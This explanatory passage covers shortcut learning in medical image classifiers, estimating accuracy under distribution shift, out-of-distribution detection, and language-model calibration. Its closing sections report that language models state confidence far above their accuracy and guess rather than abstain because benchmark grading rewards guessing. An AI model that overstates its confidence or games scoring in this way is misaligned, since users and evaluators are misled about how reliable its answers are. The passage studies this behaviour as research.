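The network trained on the balanced set scored lowest on held-back data and highest in Indiana. Someone choosing among these networks by their scores on held-back data, as is usual, would have picked the one that did worst at the outside hospitals.

The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. The network trained on both full datasets scored 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays, higher than either of the other networks, so pooling the data may have helped somewhat even though it inflated the internal score. The experiment with the five training sets is stronger evidence because those sets were alike in size and overall rate of disease.

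Training and using a network at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish with 100% accuracy between portable X-rays taken on the wards and those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, compared with 32.8%). The researchers later discovered that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency X-rays with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

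### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

In the Mount Sinai and NIH data, the hospital was a strong but imperfect clue to the disease. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers built datasets in which the source was a nearly perfect clue, because they took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of everyone else from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on such datasets to find out what the networks learned.

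DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset combined 408 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, gathered from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 from the NIH. Their second came entirely from the region of Valencia in Spain, but still used separate collections for infected and uninfected patients. The networks trained on these datasets had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on held-out X-rays from their own dataset. When each was tested on the other dataset, the AUCs fell to 0.76 and 0.70. Measured from the 0.5 that guessing would give, the first network lost about 47% of its performance and the second about 60%.

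The researchers tested several less worrying explanations for the drop. Simpler networks, which might have relied less on shortcuts, lost just as much performance. Counting only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 also did not eliminate the drop. The researchers tested this because the pictures in publications might show unusually obvious cases, while some patients in the Spanish data had tested positive without any visible signs in their lungs.

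To find the cues, the researchers mapped which parts of an X-ray most affected the network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows, and the edges of the image. The researchers then swapped the markers between an X-ray of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. For the uninfected patient, the network's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50% (log-odds of −13.86 and −0.01). For the infected patient, it fell only from 99.995% to 98.7%. This was a single pair of X-rays, but the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and hardly any had as large an effect.

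Testing at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. In the Spanish data, the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back in 58% of the images from the COVID-19 collection but in fewer than 5% of the others. Networks trained to recognise this direction or the patient's sex in one dataset could also do so in the other. If doctors at a new hospital also used the front-to-back view mostly for COVID-19 patients, a network relying on it would pass the outside test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of their networks' performance. This estimate is rough because they showed that some shortcuts could survive an outside test but didn't show how much of the remaining 0.70 to 0.76 came from them.

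Janizek told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that changing a network's design had made little difference, while changing the data had made a large one. He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study supply X-rays of both infected and uninfected patients. A network then can't use the hospital to predict infection, provided that the proportion of infected patients is similar at each one.

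### How often do medical classifiers fail elsewhere?

Classifiers often, but not always, perform much worse on data from outside hospitals. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested several network designs on four public collections of chest X-rays. The networks performed well on held-back X-rays from the collection they were trained on, where the best network for each collection had an AUC between 0.848 and 0.944, but they performed significantly worse on the other collections.

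Networks trained on the CheXpert collection lost up to 0.411 in the area under the precision-recall curve, a larger fall than in the AUC. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. It falls when the condition is rarer, even if the network ranks patients just as well, so some of this loss may come from differences in how common the conditions are, which don't affect the AUC.

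By contrast, *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes a network with an AUC of 0.82 on its internal test and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets. Its internal score was far below the 0.99 of the networks that relied on shortcuts, and at a fixed threshold it found only about half of the COVID-19 cases. An AUC of 0.82 may be closer to the best achievable from chest X-rays, in which case 0.99 should have made people suspicious.

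A classifier for throat images also scored nearly as well on external images as on internal ones. *Multicenter Clinical Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Classification Model* reports an AUC of 0.89 on internal images, 0.85 on Greek images and 0.88 on Spanish images.

It isn't clear that performance in outside tests is improving over time, and better internal scores don't guarantee that it is. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*, a review of models that predict how well a cancer has responded to treatment, found that AUCs rose slightly in internal tests between 2019 and 2026 but tended to fall in outside tests. The review compares different models tested on different patients and rates the certainty of its pooled estimates as very low, so this trend could easily have other causes.

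### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In the sheep and goats example, suppose a third classifier relies on the animal and is right 95% of the time. It has the same test accuracy as the classifier that relies on the background, but on the farms it scores 95% and the other scores 50%. Nothing in the training data or the test score favours one over the other. Which one training produces depends on details such as the network's design, the order of the training pictures and the random starting weights.

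In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues used the term underspecification for cases where the data are consistent with several solutions, so that models with equal test scores can behave differently in use. A network can also rely on a shortcut that every other network trained on the data learns too.

*Elbow trauma in children* compares two models that detect abnormalities in X-rays of children's elbows. Their AUCs on internal data were 0.983 and 0.975, which would give a hospital little reason to prefer either. On 120 outside patients, the AUCs fell to 0.916 and 0.793. The first model raised a false alarm for 12 of the 61 children with normal X-rays, and the second for 32.

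Two networks of the same design can also differ in what they respond to. Carter and colleagues took images reduced to 5% of their pixels, which one ResNet18 classified with 94.8% accuracy, and gave them to a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting weights. Its accuracy was 25.8%. They infer that many different patterns in CIFAR-10 are enough to predict the labels, and that each network happens to learn some of them. However, they had selected the pixels to suit the first network, so the result doesn't mean the two would disagree nearly as often on full photographs.

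This randomness also makes published models difficult to check. DeGrave told Physics World that researchers often publish directions for making a model instead of the model itself, and that the same directions can produce a range of models. His team therefore trained and examined hundreds. Choosing between models with equal scores requires a further test in which the candidate cues point to different answers, such as one on X-rays from a hospital that uses different markers.

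### When the cue is a real regularity

Sheep often stand on grass, so someone who glimpses a distant white shape in a meadow is right to think of a sheep, and it is reasonable for a classifier to use the same information. Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks also use cues that people don't notice but that carry over to new pictures. Whether relying on these cues is a fault depends on where people will use the classifier and what they want to know.

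The cue improves the classifier's answers if its link to the label is stable wherever people use the classifier. The network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays ranks patients from that mixture with an AUC of 0.931, and it would keep doing so as long as the two hospitals' patients, equipment and rates of pneumonia stayed the same. But a doctor at Mount Sinai sees only Mount Sinai patients, so the hospital can't help to tell them apart, and the network's AUC for them is 0.805.

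A cue can even hold at every hospital and still be useless for diagnosing new patients. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung therefore also show a tube, which is easier to detect than the collapse. A network that relied on tubes might do well in tests at hospitals all over the world, but in an emergency department it could miss patients who need a tube and have not yet been given one.

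## Can a network's confidence reveal its errors on new data?

Testing a medical classifier at an outside hospital requires labelled X-rays from that hospital. Most hospitals have plenty of X-rays but far fewer with a confirmed diagnosis, so it would help to estimate the network's accuracy without labels. The simplest estimate is the network's average confidence across the hospital's X-rays.

### Mean confidence as an estimate of accuracy

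If the network is calibrated on the new data, this works exactly. A share $p$ of the answers given at confidence $p$ are right, so averaging over all the answers gives

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y}=Y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y}=Y\mid\hat{P})\big]=\mathbb{E}[\hat{P}]$$

If a network is calibrated on new data, its accuracy there equals its mean confidence, which can be computed without labels. But a network calibrated on the old data may not stay calibrated on the new.

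Suppose a network classifies 1,000 unlabelled scans from a new hospital with a mean confidence of 92%. If we use that confidence to estimate its accuracy, we expect 80 errors. But its true accuracy on these scans is 74%, so it makes 260. The estimate is too high by 18 percentage points, the full amount of the network's overconfidence, so the network appears to generalise better than it does.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) estimated accuracy on many shifted datasets and used the labels only to check the estimates. For ImageNet networks under natural shifts, such as the rebuilt test set, mean confidence differed from true accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on average. Temperature scaling on the original data reduced the average difference to 6.0 points.

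One correction estimates accuracy on the new data by subtracting the fall in mean confidence from the accuracy on the old labelled data. Suppose the network in the invented case was right on 90% of scans at its original hospital, with a mean confidence of 96%. Its mean confidence fell by four points at the new hospital, so its estimated accuracy there is 86%. This corrects for the overconfidence the network already had, but not for the overconfidence added by the move. In the ImageNet tests, the estimate was off by 5.8 points after temperature scaling, hardly better than using mean confidence itself as the estimate.

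### Using a threshold

Garg and colleagues propose counting low confidences instead of averaging all of them:

1. Measure the network's error rate on labelled examples from the original source that it was not trained on.
2. Find the confidence threshold that puts exactly that share of these examples below it.
3. Count the share of the new, unlabelled examples that fall below the same threshold. This is the estimated error rate.

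The invented network misclassified 10% of scans at its original hospital. Suppose its confidence was below 81% on 10% of the scans there, which makes 81% the threshold. If 240 of the 1,000 new scans fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 76%, close to the true 74%. The mean confidence can still be 92%, for example if these 240 scans average 73% and the rest average 98%.

The method allows for the network being right on some scans below the threshold. Of 100 such scans at the original hospital, it might be wrong on 60 and right on 40. The threshold was chosen so that the number of scans below it equals the total number of errors, so there must be another 40 errors above it. The estimate is correct at the new hospital if the two numbers are still equal there.

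The table gives the average error of the estimates, in percentage points, after temperature scaling. The threshold here applies to entropy, which measures how spread out the softmax probabilities are. Entropy did slightly better than confidence in most of the tests.

| New data | Mean confidence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rebuilt test set | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, damaged pictures | 11.9 | 3.9 |
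| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, damaged pictures | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, the classes stayed the same but contained different subtypes, as when a network learns "dog" from some breeds and is tested on others. The threshold still gave better estimates than mean confidence, but they were typically off by 11 or 18 points, which makes them of little use.

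Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple classifier that relies partly on a shortcut and partly on a cue that always points to the right class, though sometimes only weakly. The classifier therefore makes mistakes only when the shortcut points to the wrong class and the other cue is weak. If the shortcut fails more often, the numbers of errors and of examples below the threshold increase by the same factor, so the estimate stays correct.

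The threshold method can go wrong if the other cue is unreliable too. The network in the sheep and goats example always followed the background, with 99.5% confidence when the animal seemed to match it and 62% when it didn't. About 12% of the test pictures got the lower confidence, but the error rate was only 5%, so about 41% of this group must fall below the threshold. (We can assume that tiny differences in confidence order these pictures at random.) On the farms, half of the pictures are in this group, so the estimated error rate is 41% of one half, or about 20%, while the true rate is 50%. Mean confidence gives almost the same wrong estimate.

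### Agreement between networks

Comparing a network with a second one can also help estimate its error rate on new pictures. If two networks each have an error rate of 10%, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of the pictures. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same pictures, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the pictures. The test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the rate of disagreement. This was roughly true even for CIFAR-10 networks that were trained on only 2,000 pictures and got more than half of the test pictures wrong.

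Jiang and colleagues prove that, on average, two networks agree as often as one network is correct if the whole collection of networks that training could produce is calibrated. For example, 80% of these networks might classify each picture in a group as a cat and 20% as a dog. Two networks drawn at random then agree on such a picture with a probability of $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. If 80% of the pictures do show cats and the rest dogs, a random network is correct with a probability of $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$. If only 60% showed cats, two networks would agree just as often, but a random network would be correct only 56% of the time.

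Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that estimating error from disagreement between networks is circular. To know that disagreement equals error on new data, one must know that the networks are calibrated on that data, and checking this requires labels. They also found that a group of networks is less well calibrated where its members disagree more, which is where a reliable estimate would be most useful. In their analysis, the expected disagreement is the combined networks' own predicted error rate, so it depends on much the same assumption as mean confidence.

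Disagreement between networks gives mixed results as an estimate of error under distribution shift. Jiang and colleagues tested pretrained networks on photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. Disagreement was close to the error rate for most combinations of training and test style, but not when networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. In the ImageNet tests by Garg and colleagues, estimates based on disagreement were off by 6.2 points under natural shifts, about as much as those based on mean confidence.

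Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use agreement differently. Recht and colleagues had found that networks' accuracies on the old and new ImageNet pictures lie close to a straight line. With that line, one could predict a network's new accuracy from its old one, but drawing it requires labels for the new pictures. Baek and colleagues found that the rates at which pairs of networks agree often lie on nearly the same line. With $\Phi^{-1}$ for the probit, the inverse of the bell-curve function $\Phi$, the line is

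$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old}) + b$$

The slope $a$ and intercept $b$ can be fitted to the rates at which pairs of networks agree on the old and the new pictures. The formula then predicts a network's new accuracy from its old accuracy. For the rebuilt ImageNet set, the agreement rates give $a=0.972$ and $b=-0.274$. A network with 80% accuracy on the old pictures has a probit of 0.842, so the line predicts a probit of 0.544 on the new ones, or 70.7% accuracy. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 68.7%, and a difference of two points is typical for this dataset.

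The method includes a check that needs no labels. If the agreement rates don't lie on a line, the accuracies probably don't either. A line explained only 23% of the variation in agreement on tissue scans and 42% on pictures from wildlife cameras. A refined version of the method missed by 5.5 points on the scans and 5.0 on the wildlife pictures. The threshold method, which has no comparable check, missed by about 12 points on both. Mean confidence did slightly better than either method on the wildlife pictures, missing by 4.5 points.

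Someone with only one network can save copies of it during training and compare them. The estimates for one such ImageNet network were off by 3.6 points on the rebuilt set.

The two lines did not match for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, and Baek and colleagues don't claim that they always do. The lines might also not match if the networks learned a shortcut. If every network learned to tell sheep from goats by the background, they would all agree on the farms but be wrong half the time.

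### Why no method works for every shift

Two shifts can produce identical unlabelled data but different accuracies. Suppose half the patients at the original hospital are ill. A shadow appears on 90% of the ill patients' scans and 30% of the healthy patients' scans. A network that answers "ill" whenever it detects a shadow is right 80% of the time. At the new hospital, only 36% of scans show a shadow, compared with 60% before. This could have happened in two ways:

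- **Illness is rarer.** Only 10% of patients are ill, but each group's scans look the same as before. The network is right for 90% of the ill and 70% of the healthy, so its accuracy is 72%.
- **Shadows are rarer, but mean the same.** As before, 75% of patients with a shadow are ill and 87.5% of those without one are healthy. The network's accuracy is 83%.

The same labelled old scans and unlabelled new scans can be consistent with two different kinds of change. Under label shift, the frequency of each diagnosis changes, but scans for a given diagnosis look the same as before. Under covariate shift, the mix of scans changes, but the probability of each diagnosis for a given scan stays the same. If the network's accuracy on the new scans differs between these two cases, an estimate based only on this data will be wrong in at least one, because it must be the same in both. More scans of the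 same kind wouldn't help, but assuming either label shift or covariate shift would be enough to calculate the accuracy.

Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, one can determine its accuracy on new data only if what one knows about the shift fixes the probability of every label given the input. Those probabilities would also be enough to build the best possible classifier for the new data. Every method of estimating accuracy without labels therefore relies on an assumption about the shift, whether or not its designers state it.

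### Declining to answer

Confidence can also help a user pick out the answers that are likely to be wrong and send those scans to a doctor. This is less demanding than estimating overall accuracy, because the confidence values can all be too high as long as wrong answers tend to have lower values than right ones.

Suppose the invented network is 94% confident whenever it is right and 86% confident whenever it is wrong. Its mean confidence is still about 92%, so it is as overconfident as before. But if it declined to answer whenever its confidence was below 90%, it would avoid all 260 errors.

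Real networks don't separate right answers from wrong ones this cleanly. Researchers therefore report coverage, the share of inputs the network answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. If the hospital withholds the 300 least confident answers and these contain 200 of the 260 errors, coverage is 70% and selective risk is 60 out of 700, or 8.6%. The hospital still needs some labelled scans to measure this risk.

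Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed confidence as a baseline for detecting both errors and out-of-distribution inputs. They observed that networks tend to be more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones or in answers to out-of-distribution inputs. Their claim is about relative confidence, because they noted that softmax rarely gives all classes equal probabilities for an out-of-distribution input. The survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their baseline as still hard to beat.

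Confidence can also fail to rank wrong predictions below correct ones. The patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved received about the same confidence as correctly classified photographs, and a ReLU network becomes highly confident about almost any input that is far enough from its training data.

### Misclassified inputs and foreign inputs

A score that detects foreign inputs may be poor at detecting mistakes on ordinary ones. Suppose a network classifies images as cat, dog or truck. A blurry photograph of a cat gets logits of 12 for dog, 11.5 for cat and 0 for truck. Both animal logits are high but close together, so the network wrongly predicts dog with only 62% confidence. A foreign image gets logits of 3, 0 and 0. It matches no class strongly, but the confidence is 91% because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

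Confidence correctly flags the blurry cat but misses the foreign image. A score based on the overall size of the logits, such as the energy score, does the opposite. Ignoring its sign, the energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, which is 12.5 for the cat and 3.1 for the foreign image.

Many detectors were designed to detect foreign inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which uses temperature scaling and small changes to each input to widen the gap in softmax scores between ordinary and foreign images. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of ordinary images, ODIN reduced the share of foreign images accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%. This result does not measure how well ODIN detects the network's mistakes on ordinary images.

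In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested the detection of misclassified and foreign images together. They mixed ordinary and foreign images and counted every accepted foreign image as an error. On ImageNet with clearly foreign images, the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage was 9.8% for plain confidence and 19.2% for ODIN.

Training can make a network better at detecting unfamiliar data but worse at detecting its own mistakes. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 with CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another. This slightly improved the network's accuracy and made it better at detecting MNIST digits as foreign, but made its confidence less reliable for identifying its own mistakes.

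The proposed remedy uses two scores with separate cut-offs, one for rejecting inputs unlike the training data and one for rejecting doubtful answers. The table shows the average selective risk when the first score is the distance between an image's features and those of the nearest training images, and the second is ordinary confidence.

| Test images | Confidence alone | Distance alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
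| CIFAR-100 and similar foreign images | 20.3% | 22.1% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-100 and clearly foreign images | 36.8% | 34.7% | 33.5% |
| ImageNet and similar foreign images | 24.1% | 26.1% | 22.9% |
| ImageNet and clearly foreign images | 9.8% | 10.3% | 7.9% |

The second score helped more when the foreign images were very different from the training images. The rows are not comparable with each other, because the risk also depends on how many foreign images are in the mixture.

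The measure also favours using two scores because it takes the best pair of cut-offs for the test images at each level of coverage. Since one score can always be ignored, two can never do worse than one. For a fairer test, Li and colleagues chose the cut-offs on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the foreign images, then applied them to CIFAR-100 mixed with MNIST. They measured F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of ordinary images that the network answers correctly. With both scores, F1 was 26.0, only one to two points higher than with a foreign-image score alone (24.9) or confidence alone (24.4).

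Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, try to use a single score for every detection task, including detecting adversarial examples. Their method groups the patterns of activity in several layers and learns which classes each group usually goes with. It then compares the activity for a new image with the activity typical of the predicted class. They report better results than existing methods on VGG16 and ViT-B/16.

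### Checking whether the answer is stable

Another way to find doubtful answers is to alter the image slightly and see whether the network's answer changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared this method with using the network's confidence alone. They made six mild changes to each image, including a two-degree rotation, a slight blur and compression. Their consistency score combines how often the answer stayed the same with how little the confidence moved.

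The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. For pretrained convolutional networks with a new last layer, the AUC was 0.876 for confidence and 0.819 for consistency, even though the consistency check took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Confidence was also better on average for transformers and for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The energy score did worse than both on the pretrained networks, at 0.784, perhaps because training only the last layer had left the scale of the logits uncalibrated.

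Kalita and Singh explain why the check adds so little. Let $\gamma$ be the winning logit's lead over the runner-up, and $\Delta$ the list of changes in the logits when the image is altered. The answer can change only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

If the top logit leads the runner-up by 3, the smallest change that makes them equal lowers the top logit by 1.5 and raises the runner-up by 1.5, which gives a $\|\Delta\|_2$ of 2.12. The answers that change are therefore those with a small lead, and these already have low confidence. The check could still help if the logits moved further for wrong answers than for right ones with the same lead, but the size of the movement separated right from wrong with an AUC of only 0.515, barely better than guessing.

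In the networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaging confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of an image detected errors better than using the confidence on the original image alone, with an AUC of 0.939 compared with 0.920.

Consistency did help when the confidence itself was distorted. On images with added noise, where the networks were on average 38 points overconfident, the consistency score beat the logit lead by 0.05 to 0.11. It was also better at telling adversarial examples from ordinary images, with an AUC of 0.83 against 0.37 for confidence when each pixel value was changed by up to 2/255. An AUC below 0.5 means that the altered images usually got higher confidence than the ordinary ones.

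Both advantages have limits. Kalita and Singh fitted a combination of confidence and consistency on types of image damage other than noise. When they tested it on noise, it did barely better than confidence alone. They also tried an attack designed to keep the wrong answer stable, which lowered the AUC of the consistency score to 0.09 with changes of up to 4/255. However, only 6% of these attacks changed the network's answer, compared with 98% of ordinary attacks.

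Some errors are stable without any attack. Kalita and Singh trained networks on retinal scans, 8% of which showed drusen (deposits under the retina), and tested them on a set in which 25% did. One network recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers for them were as stable as its other wrong answers. Adjusting the logits for the new class proportions raised the average share of drusen scans recognised, across all the networks in this experiment, from 14% to 53%. This didn't require retraining, but it did require knowing how common each condition was in the new data.

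## Do language and multimodal models have the same faults?

The language models behind chatbots are classifiers too. A language model picks the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from a fixed list, based on the text so far. It uses logits, softmax and the same training penalty as an image classifier, and the correct class is the token that came next in the training text. The main differences are that its input is text and it has far more classes.

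Language models also make confident mistakes, but unlike an image classifier, they can answer "I don't know". Their test scores are also harder to trust, because much of their training text comes from the internet and may include the test questions.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, calculating the probability of each token from the tokens before it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) explains that these steps together give every possible text a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the answer has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.36.

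The probability a language model gives a sentence is the probability of one exact wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" express the same fact and divide its probability between them, so each can have a low probability even when their combined probability is high. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the whole answer is a single letter, whose probability corresponds to an image classifier's confidence.

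One can also ask the model how sure it is. If it replies "95%", it generated that number token by token, as it does any other text, and the number need not match the probability it assigned to its answer. A model could choose B with a probability of 0.6 and then write that it is 95% sure, so good calibration of the probabilities doesn't guarantee good calibration of the stated confidence, or vice versa.

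### Calibration before and after later training

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Later training turns it into an assistant, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for responses that people or automatic graders prefer.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included an early comparison of the pretrained model with the model after reinforcement learning, using multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made its confidence match its accuracy less closely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the charts.

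Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining should favour calibration. Let $A$ be the set of texts that the model rates above some threshold of probability. Suppose that 90% of what the model writes falls in $A$, but only 80% of the training text does. Now multiply the probability of every text in $A$ by a factor $s$, and rescale so that all the probabilities still add up to one. At $s=1$, the training loss changes with $s$ at the rate

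$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds} = \hat{p}(A) - p(A) = 0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$$

where $\hat{p}(A)$ is the model's share and $p(A)$ the training text's. The rate is positive, so making $s$ slightly smaller lowers the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment will tend to do so until the two shares are equal.

Language models are trained with the same kind of penalty as the image networks of 2017, which became overconfident because they could get every training picture right. Most sentences could continue in several ways, so a language model can't predict every next token correctly, and overconfidence increases its penalty even on its training text. This probably helps to keep it calibrated. Reinforcement learning removes much of this pressure because it rewards the response rather than the accuracy of the probabilities.

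For some language tasks, it isn't obvious how confident a model should be. People often disagree about whether one sentence follows from another. If 60% of annotators choose one label, a model that gives that label a probability of 95% is correct by the usual scoring but far more certain than the annotators. In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) compared human disagreement with the uncertainty of 29 models and found that the two were only loosely correlated.

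### Stated confidence on a hard exam

More recent figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in 2025. Scale AI calculates each model's calibration error from the confidence the model states in words. Scale AI squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in the ECE.

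The table shows Scale AI's results from 18 February 2026, as the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists them.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.90% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.44% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.64% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.37% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.68% | 83% |
| Nova Pro | 4.40% | 80% |

These calibration errors are much larger than the 4% to 10% typical of image classifiers in 2017. If Gemini's confidence had been the same for every answer, it would have been about 96%, even though fewer than half of the answers were right. The same calculation gives 84% for Nova Pro, although its calibration error is 30 points larger. Confidence actually varies from answer to answer, so this is only a rough guide, but Gemini's lower error seems to come from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence.

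The exam isn't a fair sample of what people ask, though. Its makers tested candidate questions on the leading models of the time and kept those the models got wrong. ImageNet-A was built in a similar way. A collection of known failures will make almost any model look overconfident. Newer models weren't used in the filtering, but they probably make some of the same mistakes.

The answer key contains errors too. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an outside investigation in 2025 suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gives the true answer when the key is wrong counts as overconfident. But chemistry, biology and medicine make up only about 18% of the exam, so even if the estimate held for all of those questions, the errors would affect about 5% of the exam, too little to explain calibration errors of 46%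 or more.

### Why language models guess

A language model could avoid many confident mistakes by admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues explain in two steps why it often doesn't.

The first step concerns pretraining. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and use the language model to sort them by calling a statement valid if its probability is above a threshold. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The share of errors in the model's own writing then satisfies

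$$\text{err} \ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ is the gap between $\hat{p}(A)$ and $p(A)$ at that threshold. For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates, so the fraction is tiny. A calibrated model that sorts 10% of the statements wrongly will therefore write errors at least about 20% of the time.

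Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one that is missing from its training text. The share of facts that appear exactly once in that text is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

A pretrained model can therefore avoid such errors only by being miscalibrated in this sense, for instance by saying "I don't know" far more often than its training text does. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, accept that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated by this measure. Because the measure only compares what the model writes with its training text, a model could fail it and still state confidences that match its accuracy.

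The second step concerns later training, which could teach the model to abstain, but most benchmarks give no credit for that. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine of them, including Humanity's Last Exam, mark each answer simply right or wrong. On these, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers and state the charge in the question. The instructions name a confidence threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model with a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth

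$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right is then worth $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so the model should abstain. Under ordinary grading the same guess is worth plus 0.6. An answer with a 90% chance of being right is still worth giving, at plus 0.6.

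The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one abstains, and the other guesses and gets 8 right. The model that guesses has higher accuracy, at 68% against 60%. But if a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, it scores 68 − 96 = −28, and the model that abstains scores 60.

Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower. It did better than o4-mini once the question stated the scoring rule.

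They also gave the questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, stating rules equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but Kalai and colleagues found that all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. A score below zero at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers given were wrong, although the models were told to answer only when at least 75% sure.

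A simple fix reduced these errors. Each model answered every question twice, compared the answers and abstained if they disagreed. Under ordinary grading this lowered the accuracy of all four models, since some of the discarded answers were right. When the question included the grading rule, the fix improved every model's score at every penalty, though it took a slightly different form when the penalty was zero.

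The experiment shows that ordinary grading gives developers a reason to reject a useful fix, but it doesn't measure how much of today's guessing arose that way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations do not directly cause the false answers. Still, the argument about incentives needs only the arithmetic of the scoring rule, which is hard to dispute.

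### Familiar objects with one detail changed

Multimodal models accept pictures or sound as well as text. Those that answer questions about pictures are usually built on a language model, and they can inherit the patterns it learned about what pictures normally show.

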